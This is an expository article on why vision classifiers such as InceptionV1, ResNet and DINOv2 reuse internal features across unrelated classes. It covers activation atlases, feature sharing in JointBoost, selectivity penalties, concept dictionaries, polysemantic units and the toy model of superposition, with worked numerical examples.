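# Reuse of internal features across unrelated categories in vision models

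## Units, features and class scores

A neural network that classifies images turns a picture into a list of numbers, one for each category it covers, and picks the category with the largest number. To produce the list, it computes thousands of intermediate quantities. An algorithm, not an engineer, determines what these quantities are during training, by adjusting the network until it labels example pictures correctly. Some of them affect the number for only one category, while others raise the numbers for several categories, which occasionally seem unrelated.

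In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019) found features shared by unrelated categories in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they found that an internal pattern for something round, shiny and metallic counted towards "scuba diver" and also counted strongly towards "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network's locomotive detectors also respond to air tanks. Another pattern matched both the red stitching of a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a great white shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark"; with a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". In tests on 1,000 images of the original class, patches chosen in this way changed the answer to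 the target class about two times in five.

The reuse therefore affects the network's answers, but it is harder to say what the reuse consists of. An air tank and a locomotive may share a visual feature that the network represents once and uses for both classes, or training may have put two unrelated detectors in the same part of the network.

### How a network arrives at a score

A network computes in layers, each made up of units (also called neurons or channels). A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in networks like InceptionV1, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, while the activations vary from image to image. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same unit to every patch of the image, so the unit's output is a map of activations. Before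 the final step, InceptionV1 averages each map into a single number.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a watery background. In an ideal classifier, each neuron would respond to one specific feature, such as the colour red (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Because neurons in real networks don't always do this, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) ties features to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, for instance 0.7 times one unit plus 0.7 times another. The simplest direction is a single unit. A 2025 survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defines features in the same way. *Zoom In* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how far networks consist of meaningful features.

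The round, metallic pattern that Carter and colleagues found for the diver and the locomotive is a direction, not a unit. They sampled one patch from each of a million images and recorded a whole layer's activations on each patch. They then arranged the results on a plane, with similar ones close together, and averaged neighbouring results. Because the pattern is an average over many lists of activations, it does not show whether any single unit serves both classes.

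The last step of the network is the simplest one. For each class k, the network computes a class score (the technical word is logit):

score_k = Σ_j w_kj a_j + b_k

Here a_j is the activation of unit j in the final hidden layer, w_kj is the weight from that unit to class k, and b_k is a constant for the class. The product w_kj a_j is the contribution of unit j to class k.

In a hypothetical example, a unit that responds to water has an activation of 2.0 on a picture. Its weights are 0.8 to "starfish", 0.5 to "hippopotamus" and −0.6 to "streetcar", so it contributes 1.6 to the starfish score, 1.0 to the hippopotamus score and −1.2 to the streetcar score. The same unit raises the scores of two very different animals and lowers the score of a vehicle.

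The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between the two scores. The water unit puts hippopotamus 2.2 points further ahead of streetcar, which multiplies the odds of hippopotamus over streetcar by e^2.2, or about nine. Subtracting 0.5 from the unit's weight to every class would remove its contribution to hippopotamus but leave all the probabilities unchanged. A positive weight therefore supports a class only relative to the same unit's weights to other classes.

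In earlier layers, no single weight connects a unit to a class, because other layers lie between them. Carter and colleagues approximated a unit's contribution to a class score by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score changes as the activation rises. In the final layer, this gradient is w_kj and the approximation is exact. In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the rest of the image, and Carter and colleagues warned that the class labels this method gives for early layers can be somewhat chaotic.

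Suppose a second unit responds to the knobbly skin of a starfish and, for an unrelated reason, to the open mouth of a hippopotamus. Training could give it the same weights as the water unit, so at an activation of 2.0 it would make the same contributions. The weights show that a unit contributes to both class scores, and how strongly, but not why. The reason depends on what makes a_j rise, and the formula takes a_j as given.

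A list of the classes that a direction favours may not show whether they share a visual feature either. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) applied two statistical methods to the class outputs of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Principal component analysis looks for the directions along which the outputs vary most. The top five classes on one such component were zebra, tiger, chickadee, school bus and yellow lady's slipper (an orchid). Strong contrast might explain this grouping, and yellow would explain part of it, but it could also be a coincidence. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other, grouped zebra with tiger, triceratops, prairie chicken and warthog. Lu judged the lists from the second method to be more visually consistent. Both methods used the same outputs, so how odd a group of classes looks depends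 partly on the direction the researcher picks.

### Distance in meaning and distance in appearance

Deciding whether two classes are unrelated requires a measure of relatedness. Such measures are usually based on WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of "is a" relations, in which a retriever is a dog, a dog is a canine, and so on up to "entity". One common measure of similarity is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps on the shortest path between the two classes. Another is the depth of their most specific shared ancestor.

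*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) gives the full WordNet paths of three classes. "Golden retriever" is at level 18 of the hierarchy, "garbage truck" at level 12 and "coral reef" at level 8. The retriever shares ancestors with the truck down to "whole", at level 4, but with the reef only down to "object", at level 3, so it is closer to the truck by common ancestor. It is closer to the reef by number of steps along the printed paths, with 20 steps to the reef and 22 to the truck, because WordNet has fewer levels above reefs than above trucks. The retriever is far from both classes by either measure, and it would be unwise to conclude much from which one is closer.

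The semantic similarity measures agree on the broad ordering of class pairs. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, compared five measures over all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and found an average rank correlation of 0.89. All five use the same WordNet hierarchy, which must contribute to the agreement. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) applied the path measure to CIFAR-100 and to a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and found two main groups, animals and artificial objects. A pair with one class from each group is a fairly safe example of semantic distance.

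Text can also be used to measure how similar two classes are. Lu describes two earlier systems that represented the meaning of each class by a list of 500 numbers, which word2vec had learned from Wikipedia. Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar lists. This measure can reflect that deer live in forests, which a pure hierarchy of kinds cannot, so two classes may be far apart in WordNet but fairly close in the text-based measure.

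None of these measures uses images. Brust and Denzler also computed five measures of visual similarity, including pixel differences, a descriptor of overall scene layout, and the rate at which trained networks confused two classes. The combined visual ranking correlated with the combined semantic ranking at only 0.23, while a baseline that records only whether two classes are the same gives 0.17. The 0.23 probably exaggerates the gap between visual and semantic similarity, because the visual measures hardly agreed among themselves (0.17 on average), and the networks' confusions alone correlated with the semantic ranking at 0.39. Still, the disagreements follow a pattern. The three largest all paired "forest" with an animal. WordNet places the two far apart, but photographs of the animal usually have a forest-like background. Orchids and sunflowers show the opposite, since both are flowers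 but look little alike.

Lu measured the visual similarity of classes from GoogLeNet's outputs and found "football helmet" among the five nearest neighbours of "soccer ball", although the two are distant in WordNet. For "mushroom", the network's neighbours were other fungi, while WordNet's were cucumber, artichoke, cardoon, broccoli and cauliflower, which seems the odder grouping. *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) points out that WordNet leaves out colour pattern, proportion and context, all of which are available to a vision model.

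Filus and colleagues compared classes using only the final-layer weights. They treated each class's weights as its template and measured the angle between templates. Bolete, a mushroom, was close to coral reef in one network; in another, toucan was close to green mamba and robin to stage. They suggest these similarities arise because boletes and corals both grow in clusters, the toucan and the snake share green markings and surroundings, and musical instruments on a stage resemble the branches on which robins perch. These explanations are plausible guesses from inspecting images, and the study did not test them by altering the images.

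Pairs like these stand out because networks mostly share features between classes with related meanings. Filus and colleagues found that the classes a network treats as most similar typically share an ancestor at level 7 or 8 of the category hierarchy, about as specific as "animal" or "wheeled vehicle". *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traced the neurons with the most influence on each class in a vision transformer and found similar patterns of neuron use for similar classes. *Choose Your Neuron* (2018) ranked neurons by the gradient of the class score. The rankings correlated at 0.817 between images of the same class and at 0.076 across pairs of classes.

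*Linking in Style* (2024) altered each of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of the network ResNet-50 in turn, generated an image to match, and ran the classifier on that image. It counted a unit as relevant to a class if the probability of the class changed by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to a single class and a few to several. This threshold excludes units that have only a small effect on each of many classes, so "a few" is likely to understate how much sharing there is.

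### Three explanations for a shared unit

Three things could explain why one unit supports distant classes. This division is provisional, and only one of the three names, "polysemantic", is a standard term.

A *shared-property unit* responds to one property that several classes share, such as a part, a setting or a look. The water unit above is invented, but Carter and colleagues found a real example in the middle layers of InceptionV1, where the patterns for open water supported "starfish" and "stingray" as well as "lakeside" and "hippopotamus". A pattern for windows supported both "fireboat" and "streetcar", with water in the background favouring "fireboat" and buildings favouring "streetcar". The property need not belong to the object in the label. *DiG-IN* (2023) edited a photograph to increase the activation of one last-layer neuron tied to the class "fiddler crab", and the sand in the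 background became more prominent. Decreasing the activation removed the sand. Sand would also raise the score of any other class with a large weight from that neuron.

A *union unit* responds to several different-looking cases of the same thing. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and that later units respond to both. Union units seldom join distant classes, since their cases belong to the same thing. They are easy to misread because a researcher who sees two dissimilar sets of pictures may take them for two unrelated features.

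A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated features. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images synthesised to excite the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. They attributed such units to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) later distinguished superposition from composition, in which a network builds its representations by combining features.

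The boundaries depend on what counts as a single property. Carter and colleagues called their diver–locomotive pattern a "multi-use" feature and described such detectors as reacting to very different concepts that look alike. By that description, the diver and locomotive images share a property, polished, rounded metal. The baseball and the shark are harder to classify, because red marks against white might be one visual feature, or stitching and teeth might be two features combined in one unit. The two explanations lead to different predictions. A detector for rounded metal should also respond to a kettle, whereas a unit that merely combines air tanks with locomotives would not be expected to.

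### Two senses of "entangled"

Researchers describe the contents of a network as entangled in two situations that are easy to run together. In the first, unrelated features sit in one unit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka have this in mind when they define "feature disentanglement" as the task of resolving polysemanticity. In the second, the codes for two factors depend on each other, so that the way a network represents content, for example, changes with the style of the picture. Olah and colleagues regarded the separation of polysemantic neurons as essentially the problem that the literature on disentangled representations studies, though they added that this literature concentrates on known factors in models that generate images. The two problems are related, but a network can have either one without the other. An invented layer of two units shows the first without the second:

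| Picture | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, photograph | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, sketch | 2 | 0 |
| Car, photograph | 2 | 2 |
| Car, sketch | 3 | 1 |

The first unit responds to both content and style, with a higher activation for a car than for a cat and for a sketch than for a photograph, so an activation of 2 could mean either a sketched cat or a photographed car. The codes for content and style are still independent, because changing a photograph to a sketch always adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second, whatever the picture shows. The sum of the two units gives the content (2 for a cat, 4 for a car), and their difference gives the style.

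In the reverse case, four units might respond to photographed cats, sketched cats, photographed cars and sketched cars, respectively. Each has a single meaning, so none is polysemantic. But changing a photograph to a sketch moves the activation from the first unit to the second for a cat, and from the third to the fourth for a car. The network has no common code for "sketch", and it has no mixed units that could be separated to obtain one.

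## Parts, settings and shapes that many classes share

A classifier can use far fewer detectors if its classes share features than if each class has its own detector. Ten yes/no features have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, so ten units could in principle distinguish all 1,000 classes in ImageNet's standard task.

The final-layer formula can identify the class from such a code. Suppose each unit outputs 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Each class has a weight of +1 from the units whose features it has and −1 from the others, and its constant b_k is minus the number of features it has. A class scores 0 when the picture has exactly its features, and each mismatch lowers the score by 1. The right class therefore gets the highest score, even though each unit has a positive weight to 512 classes.

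No real classifier is likely to use so few features. When every combination of features belongs to some class, a mistake about one feature leads to the wrong class. Dietterich and Bakiri's error-correcting output codes reduce this risk by giving each class a longer code than it needs and choosing the class whose code differs from the observed one in the fewest places. The features also have to be visible properties of the objects, and few such properties would divide ImageNet in half.

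The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has about two units for every ImageNet class, so a shortage of units can't be the only reason classes share features. Sharing also saves training data. Pictures of buses, houses and streetcars can all help train a general window detector, whereas a detector for streetcar windows alone could learn only from pictures of streetcars.

### Training detectors jointly

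Before deep networks dominated image recognition, Torralba, Murphy and Freeman measured how many fewer features object detectors need when classes share them, in *Sharing features for multiclass object detection* (2004). They gave a fuller account, including the saving in data, in *Sharing visual features for multiclass and multiview object detection* (2007). Their detectors for mugs, chairs, traffic lights and other objects consisted of simple tests, each comparing one image feature with a threshold. Each feature measured how well one of 2,000 small patches, cut from training pictures, matched the image in the expected place.

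The score of class c is the sum of the results of M tests:

H(v, c) = Σ_m h_m(v, c)

Here v is the list of feature values at one position in the image, and H estimates the log-odds that an object of class c is there. The training method, boosting, adds one test at a time. After each round it gives more weight to the examples that the current sum gets wrong, so the next test concentrates on them.

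In the joint version, called JointBoost, each round also selects a set S of classes to share the new test:

- for a class in S, h_m = a if feature f is above the threshold θ, and h_m = b otherwise;
- for a class outside S, h_m is a constant k_c, whatever the image contains.

The algorithm searches for the feature, threshold and set of classes S that give the smallest weighted squared error, summed over all classes. The classes in S must use the same a and b, so a shared test usually fits each of them less well than a test made for that class alone. Sharing is worthwhile when the improvement across several classes outweighs this loss. Because most training examples show background, a class might be added to S merely because this lowers its score everywhere. The constant k_c prevents this, so a class is added only if the feature itself provides useful information.

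With 21 classes there are over two million possible sets, too many to try in every round. The algorithm therefore starts with the class that benefits most from a test and adds the next best class, one at a time, until it has added them all. It keeps whichever of these sets had the smallest error. On artificial data with nine classes, this shortcut did about as well as a full search.

On the same artificial data, the shared classifier needed 17 tests to reach a fixed level of performance, while separate classifiers needed 63. As Torralba and colleagues added classes, the number of tests grew roughly logarithmically for the shared classifier and linearly for separate classifiers. Growth was also linear when they allowed only pairs of classes to share a test, so the large saving depended on finding features that suited larger groups.

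They found the same contrast in photographs, with up to 29 classes. That is too few classes to distinguish logarithmic growth from other slow growth very reliably, but the gap between shared and separate features was clear. In an experiment with 12 object classes, each feature was used for 5.4 classes on average, and separate detectors needed about 2.1 times as many training examples to do equally well. For 12 views of a car, which have more in common, each feature was used for 7 views on average, and separate detectors needed about 4.8 times as many examples. Given enough features and examples, joint and separate training performed equally well, so the advantage of sharing was that it needed fewer of both.

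Joint training also changed which features the algorithm selected. It mostly picked pieces of the sign when it trained a traffic sign detector alone, but picked more general arrangements of edges when it trained that detector together with 20 others. One feature helped to separate two very different classes, heads and trash cans, from the background. Shared features may have no everyday name. For example, the features selected for faces did not correspond neatly to eyes, noses or mouths.

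The groups of classes that share a feature need not form a hierarchy. Torralba and colleagues illustrated this with the characters R, 3 and b. R and 3 share a curve at the top right, R and b share a vertical line on the left, and b and 3 share a curve at the bottom right. Any tree would have to group two of them apart from the third. Some sensible visual groupings are therefore bound to look odd when compared with a tree of kinds such as WordNet.

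Torralba and colleagues acknowledged that the more features two classes share, the more easily a detector confuses them. In a system that had to find faces and recognise their expressions, all the expressions shared the first five features. Those features could distinguish a face from the background but not a smile from a frown.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

JointBoost selects the classes that share a feature explicitly. In a neural network, every class score can draw on every unit in the last hidden layer, and training sets the weights. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether such networks benefit from units that favour a single class. They used a class selectivity index:

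SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any one class, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

They then added the index to the quantity that training minimises:

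loss = classification loss − α × mean SI

The mean is taken over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. It excludes the output layer, which has to be class-selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting, each from a different random starting point.

With no penalty or reward for selectivity, ResNet18 had a mean selectivity index of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of test pictures correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was back to about its original level. Accuracy fell increasingly as the penalty was strengthened beyond α = −3.5. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%.

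Penalizing selectivity did not help every network. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 made no difference to accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. For a network similar to VGG16, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Rewarding selectivity harmed all three networks.

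Even the unmodified units were far from single-class detectors. An index of 0.35 means a unit's average activation on the other classes is about 48% of its average on the class that activates it most. At 0.22, it is about 64%.

The penalty might have only spread each class-specific signal over several units, so that a direction was still selective even though no single unit was. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most selective directions they could find. The selectivity of these directions also fell as the penalty increased, so the network had not just spread the same signals across more units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed almost the same at every penalty. Class-specific directions seem to remain close to the output, where the network has to produce a separate score for each class.

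The index does not show why a unit responds to several classes. If a network has 100 classes and a unit's average activation is 1 on ten classes with water in them and 0 on the rest, the unit's index is about 0.83. A unit that responds in the same way to ten unrelated classes has the same index, so a penalty on selectivity affects both equally. The higher accuracy could come from better use of common parts, from several unrelated features in each unit, or from a more general benefit of the penalty during training. Leavitt and Morcos also limited their conclusions to convolutional networks that classify images, and cautioned that standard datasets might have peculiarities.

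### Water, windows and cranes in InceptionV1

The maps in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* show what shared features look like, which average responses to whole classes reveal little about. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, the sea patterns that supported "seashore" also supported "starfish" and "sea lion", although no animal was visible in them. The layer did not really distinguish lakes from oceans.

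Other settings worked the same way. Patterns of bare ground supported "sandbar", but also "doormat" and "ant", which are both found on the ground. Very few ImageNet classes are kinds of people, but many of the photographs contain people, so a person can be a useful clue to objects that otherwise have little in common. Patterns showing people supported "hammer" and "flute", which people hold, "bow tie", which they wear, and "basketball", which they play.

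A shared feature can even favour the wrong class when taken alone. In a slightly later layer, Carter and colleagues found separate groups of patterns for windows, cranes and water, which together indicated a fireboat. The window patterns supported "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat". The arithmetic might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Pattern | Contribution to fireboat | Contribution to streetcar |
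|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | 3 |
| Crane | 2 | 0 |
| Water | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 |

Windows alone make streetcar the top class, but adding the crane and the water puts another class ahead. The windows can have exactly the same meaning in both calculations. This is compositional reuse, in which several classes share a feature and the combination of features identifies the class.

The amount of sharing varies by layer. Early layers mostly represent textures and simple patterns, which indicate little about the class without their surroundings. Middle layers represent things like eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share, and the last layers correspond more closely to the classes themselves. For "cabbage", the early patterns were unspecific, the middle ones showed leaves that could belong to almost any plant, and the late ones showed leaves curled into a ball. Sand and water were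 separate patterns in the middle layer, and both strongly supported "sandbar", but they had merged into one pattern in the last layer before the class scores. A researcher who looks only at this last layer may therefore miss much of the sharing.

Carter and colleagues stated that the atlas completely loses the compositional structure of the activations, meaning how individual units or directions combine to produce them. The merged sandbar pattern, for example, could be a new feature for "sand beside water" or the two old features active together.

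### One pattern for two kinds of object

Unrelated classes still share some features in late layers, which is surprising. The pattern that resembled both baseball stitching and a shark's mouth was one of those in the last layer before the class scores that supported "great white shark". It supported many kinds of ball, and "baseball" most of all.

The choice of filter determines whether such cases are visible. One of the filters Carter and colleagues used keeps a pattern for a class only if the pattern supports that class more than any other, which would remove the baseball pattern from the shark's map. Another keeps every pattern that gives the class substantial support, even if the pattern supports another class more. Only this kind of filter can show a feature that mainly supports a different class. Carter and colleagues also plotted pairs of similar classes against each other, with patterns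 favouring one class on the left and those favouring the other on the right.

Carter and colleagues ran their pasting test with ten small pictures, or patches. It succeeded on about two in five images, and on about half when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size for each image.

A patch could change the model's answer just by covering part of the original object. If a baseball hides the head of a grey whale, the whale score may fall below the shark score. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise. This is a reasonable control for covering, but it does not isolate the effect of the baseball's stitching. A plain white ball would have been a stricter comparison because, unlike random noise, it shares the baseball's round shape, pale color and sharp outline.

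The noodle patch was less successful. It raised the network's "wok" score for a picture of a frying pan, but it reduced the "frying pan" score less than the other patches reduced the original scores in their examples. The noodle pattern strongly supported "carbonara", and Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Noodles and woks look nothing alike but share a setting, whereas the air tank and the locomotive have similar surfaces.

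They picked the patches by hand, tested one network, and warned that many comparisons between classes produce no useful patch. The success rates therefore do not estimate how common this kind of sharing is, but they are good evidence that it occurs. Adding a baseball would not raise the score for "great white shark" relative to "grey whale" unless something in the network that responds to the baseball also affected the balance between these two scores.

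The test does not show whether the shared feature responds to a single appearance common to stitching and teeth or combines separate detectors for each. A complete baseball would activate it in either case, so the change to "great white shark" fits both explanations equally well. Images intermediate between a baseball and a shark would better distinguish the two explanations.

### Which concepts each task uses in DINOv2

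InceptionV1, a network from 2014, learned from class labels. DINOv2 is a newer vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes a list of activations for each one. It learned from a huge collection of unlabeled images, so any sharing of features between classes in DINOv2 arose without training on class scores.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a sparse autoencoder to describe DINOv2's activations with a dictionary of 32,000 directions, which they call concepts. They then examined simple linear readouts of the activations for three tasks: classification, segmentation (assigning each part of an image to a category) and depth estimation. They measured the importance of concept j for output k as

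importance = (average activation of concept j) × (d_j · w_k)

where d_j is the concept's direction and w_k is the list of weights with which the readout computes output k. The second factor is the weight the readout effectively gives to the concept. This is the product of activation and weight from the final-layer formula, averaged over many images. Because of the averaging, a concept that is decisive in a few images but absent from most gets a low importance.

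Classification, segmentation and depth estimation mostly used different concepts. Classification used a large, widely scattered part of the dictionary, while the other two tasks used smaller, more compact groups. Fel and colleagues noted that part of this difference probably comes from the tasks themselves, because a readout with many classes has more outputs that draw on concepts. Within each task, the 100 most important concepts pointed in more similar directions than randomly chosen concepts did.

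For segmentation, the 50 most important concepts all responded to object edges. They followed the outlines of animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. Ears and towers are very different in meaning, but an outline helps separate either from its background.

The concepts for depth estimation respond to properties that almost any scene can have. Fel and colleagues altered images to remove particular clues to distance, for example by blurring away shadows, and measured how the concepts' activations changed. The responses fell into three groups: converging lines and perspective, shadows and gradual changes in light, and changes between fine and coarse texture. In an article accompanying the paper, however, they wrote that most of the depth concepts respond to a mixture of these clues, and that only some are strongly selective for one.

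Fel and colleagues found that classification also relied on an unexpected type of concept, which they named "Elsewhere". For a typical class, one leading concept was active on the object, such as a rabbit, and another was active almost everywhere else. This second concept depends on the object being present, so it is not a background detector. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the concept's activation on the surrounding patches disappeared. This is possible because a transformer passes information between patches, so the activations for a patch of grass can depend on a rabbit in another part of the picture.

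Elsewhere concepts can easily mislead researchers looking for shared settings. A map of where such a concept is active would highlight the grass around a rabbit or a fox, making the concept look like a grass detector. But masking the animal has a different effect from masking the grass. To establish that two classes share a setting, a researcher has to find out which part of the image causes the activation, as well as where it occurs.

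### Central to one class, background to another

A feature with a single meaning can have a different role in each class it supports. For example, sand helps define a seashore but isn't essential to a turtle. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) distinguishes these roles automatically, using a dictionary of concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

Their method sorts the concepts separately for each class. A *target* concept, such as the shell or head of a sea turtle, is essential to recognising the class. Any other concept is a *context* concept for that class. To tell them apart, the method finds the regions of an image where the concept is active, then uses CLIP to compare how well three versions of the image match the class name: the complete image, the image with those regions masked, and only those regions.

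Two ratios follow, each averaged over the images of the class:

necessity = match of the complete image / match with the concept masked

sufficiency = match of the concept's regions alone / match of the complete image

The alignment score is the mean of the two. A concept counts as a target if its alignment score is at least a set number of standard deviations above the average for that class, and as context otherwise. Since the cut-off depends on the class, the same concept can fall on different sides of it. The following numbers for a sand concept are invented:

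| Class | Complete image | Sand masked | Sand only | Necessity | Sufficiency | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea turtle | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Seashore | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

With a cut-off of 1.1 for both classes, sand would be context for the turtle and a target for the seashore. The dictionary entry and its meaning are the same in both rows, but the two classes depend on it to different degrees.

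Some context concepts occur with a class unusually often. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. Choi and Lim call a context concept a *bias* concept if its average activation on the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all the context concepts of that class. They found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across the datasets they examined. These concepts included necklaces for "mannequin" and New York City for "ice skating rink".

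To see whether such settings matter to classifiers, they divided the test images of each class into four groups by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak. They then measured the accuracy of 34 networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, followed by when only the target was strong, then when only the bias concept was strong, and was lowest when both were weak. The networks did best when the object was clear, but the usual setting was also associated with higher accuracy. Some of the difference between settings may have another cause, since photographs in unusual settings may also have unusual angles or lighting.

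The sorting depends on how well the method can locate a concept in the image. Choi and Lim described their masks as coarse, and small objects were harder to locate than large regions such as lakes. If a mask missed half of a turtle's shell, the visible half would make the shell seem less necessary than it is. The method also assumes that each dictionary entry has one meaning. An entry that responded to both sand and bread crust, for example, could still be a target for "seashore" and context for "sea turtle", and its alignment scores for these two classes would not reveal its response to bread crust.

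## Unrelated features stored in the same units

The entry for sand and bread crust is invented, but InceptionV1 contains real units that respond to unrelated things. The best known is unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of such polysemantic neurons in machine learning to work by Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. A 2017 article on feature visualization, which means synthesizing images that excite a unit, made the idea better known by showing a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Neuroscientists usually call the phenomenon mixed selectivity.

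Polysemantic units make a network's weights hard to interpret. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later unit could mean that cats, cars or both count as evidence for whatever the later unit detects. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

### A car detector that feeds dog detectors

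Another case in InceptionV1 suggests how such mixtures arise. One unit in the layer mixed4c is a clean car detector, which responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly seem to detect other things, particularly dogs, and has no clean car detector.

InceptionV1 detects cars separately in mixed4c and only later combines them with dogs, so the mixing does not seem to be a side effect of difficulty in detecting them separately. Olah and colleagues therefore described polysemantic neurons as "in some sense, deliberate". They believed that the mixing frees units for more important tasks. A later layer can still recover the dog signal accurately, provided that dogs and cars do not appear together.

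The circuit is good evidence that the network could have avoided the mixing, but weaker evidence that the mixing was useful. Training might leave a car signal in the dog units only because it does little harm there. To show a benefit, researchers would need to compare the network with one that has the same number of units but keeps the two signals apart. That comparison is difficult in InceptionV1 but easy in a very small model.

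### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained a model to squeeze a list of n feature values, x, through a layer of m units, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction in which the layer stores feature i. To read the feature back, the model takes the dot product of W_i and the activations h, adds a constant b_i, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU step). The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is W_i · W_j, the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the reading of feature i. When i and j differ, this unwanted contribution is called interference.

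Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by importance:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance I_i is the weight given to errors in feature i. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is zero in a given example. A nonzero feature takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the features are "dog", "car" and "mushroom", and the layer has two units. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so the three features cannot all avoid interference. The most even arrangement puts them at 30, 150 and 270 degrees:

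| | Dog | Car | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Unit 2 responds equally to dogs and cars, so a researcher who looked at its positive responses alone would call it polysemantic. Unit 1 distinguishes the two. Any two of the directions are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is −0.5. With b set to zero, the model reads back the following values:

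| Features present, each with value 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Car reading | Mushroom reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only a dog is present, the readings before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. When a dog and a car appear together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, and the ReLU cannot correct this. When all three features are present, their activations cancel out and the model recovers none of them.

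The alternative is to give dogs and cars a unit each and leave mushrooms out. Suppose that the features are equally important and independent, and that each has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The shared arrangement makes errors only when two or more features are present at once, and its expected error is 1.5p²(1 + p). The arrangement without mushrooms has an expected error of at least p(1 − p), which it achieves by always outputting the average value, p, for the mushroom feature.

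The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and sharing is better below that. At p = 0.01, sharing has an expected error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for ignoring mushrooms. At p = 0.5, the error from sharing is more than twice as large. If dogs and cars almost never appear in the same picture, they rarely reduce each other's readings, and storing them together causes even less error than this calculation suggests.

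The better arrangement also depends on how important each feature is. If errors about mushrooms are weighted a tenth as heavily as errors about dogs and cars, then at p = 0.1 the shared arrangement has a weighted error of 0.0116, while ignoring mushrooms gives 0.0090, so leaving mushrooms out is better. Trained models have more options than these two fixed arrangements, since they can also adjust the constants and the lengths of the directions.

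This benefit requires the ReLU. Without it, the readings of −0.5 would remain as errors. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear model always stored only the m most important features, and that their ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model stored more of them, and the less important features were the first to share directions. A negative b_i can also remove small positive interference, but it slightly lowers the correct readings unless the weights compensate.

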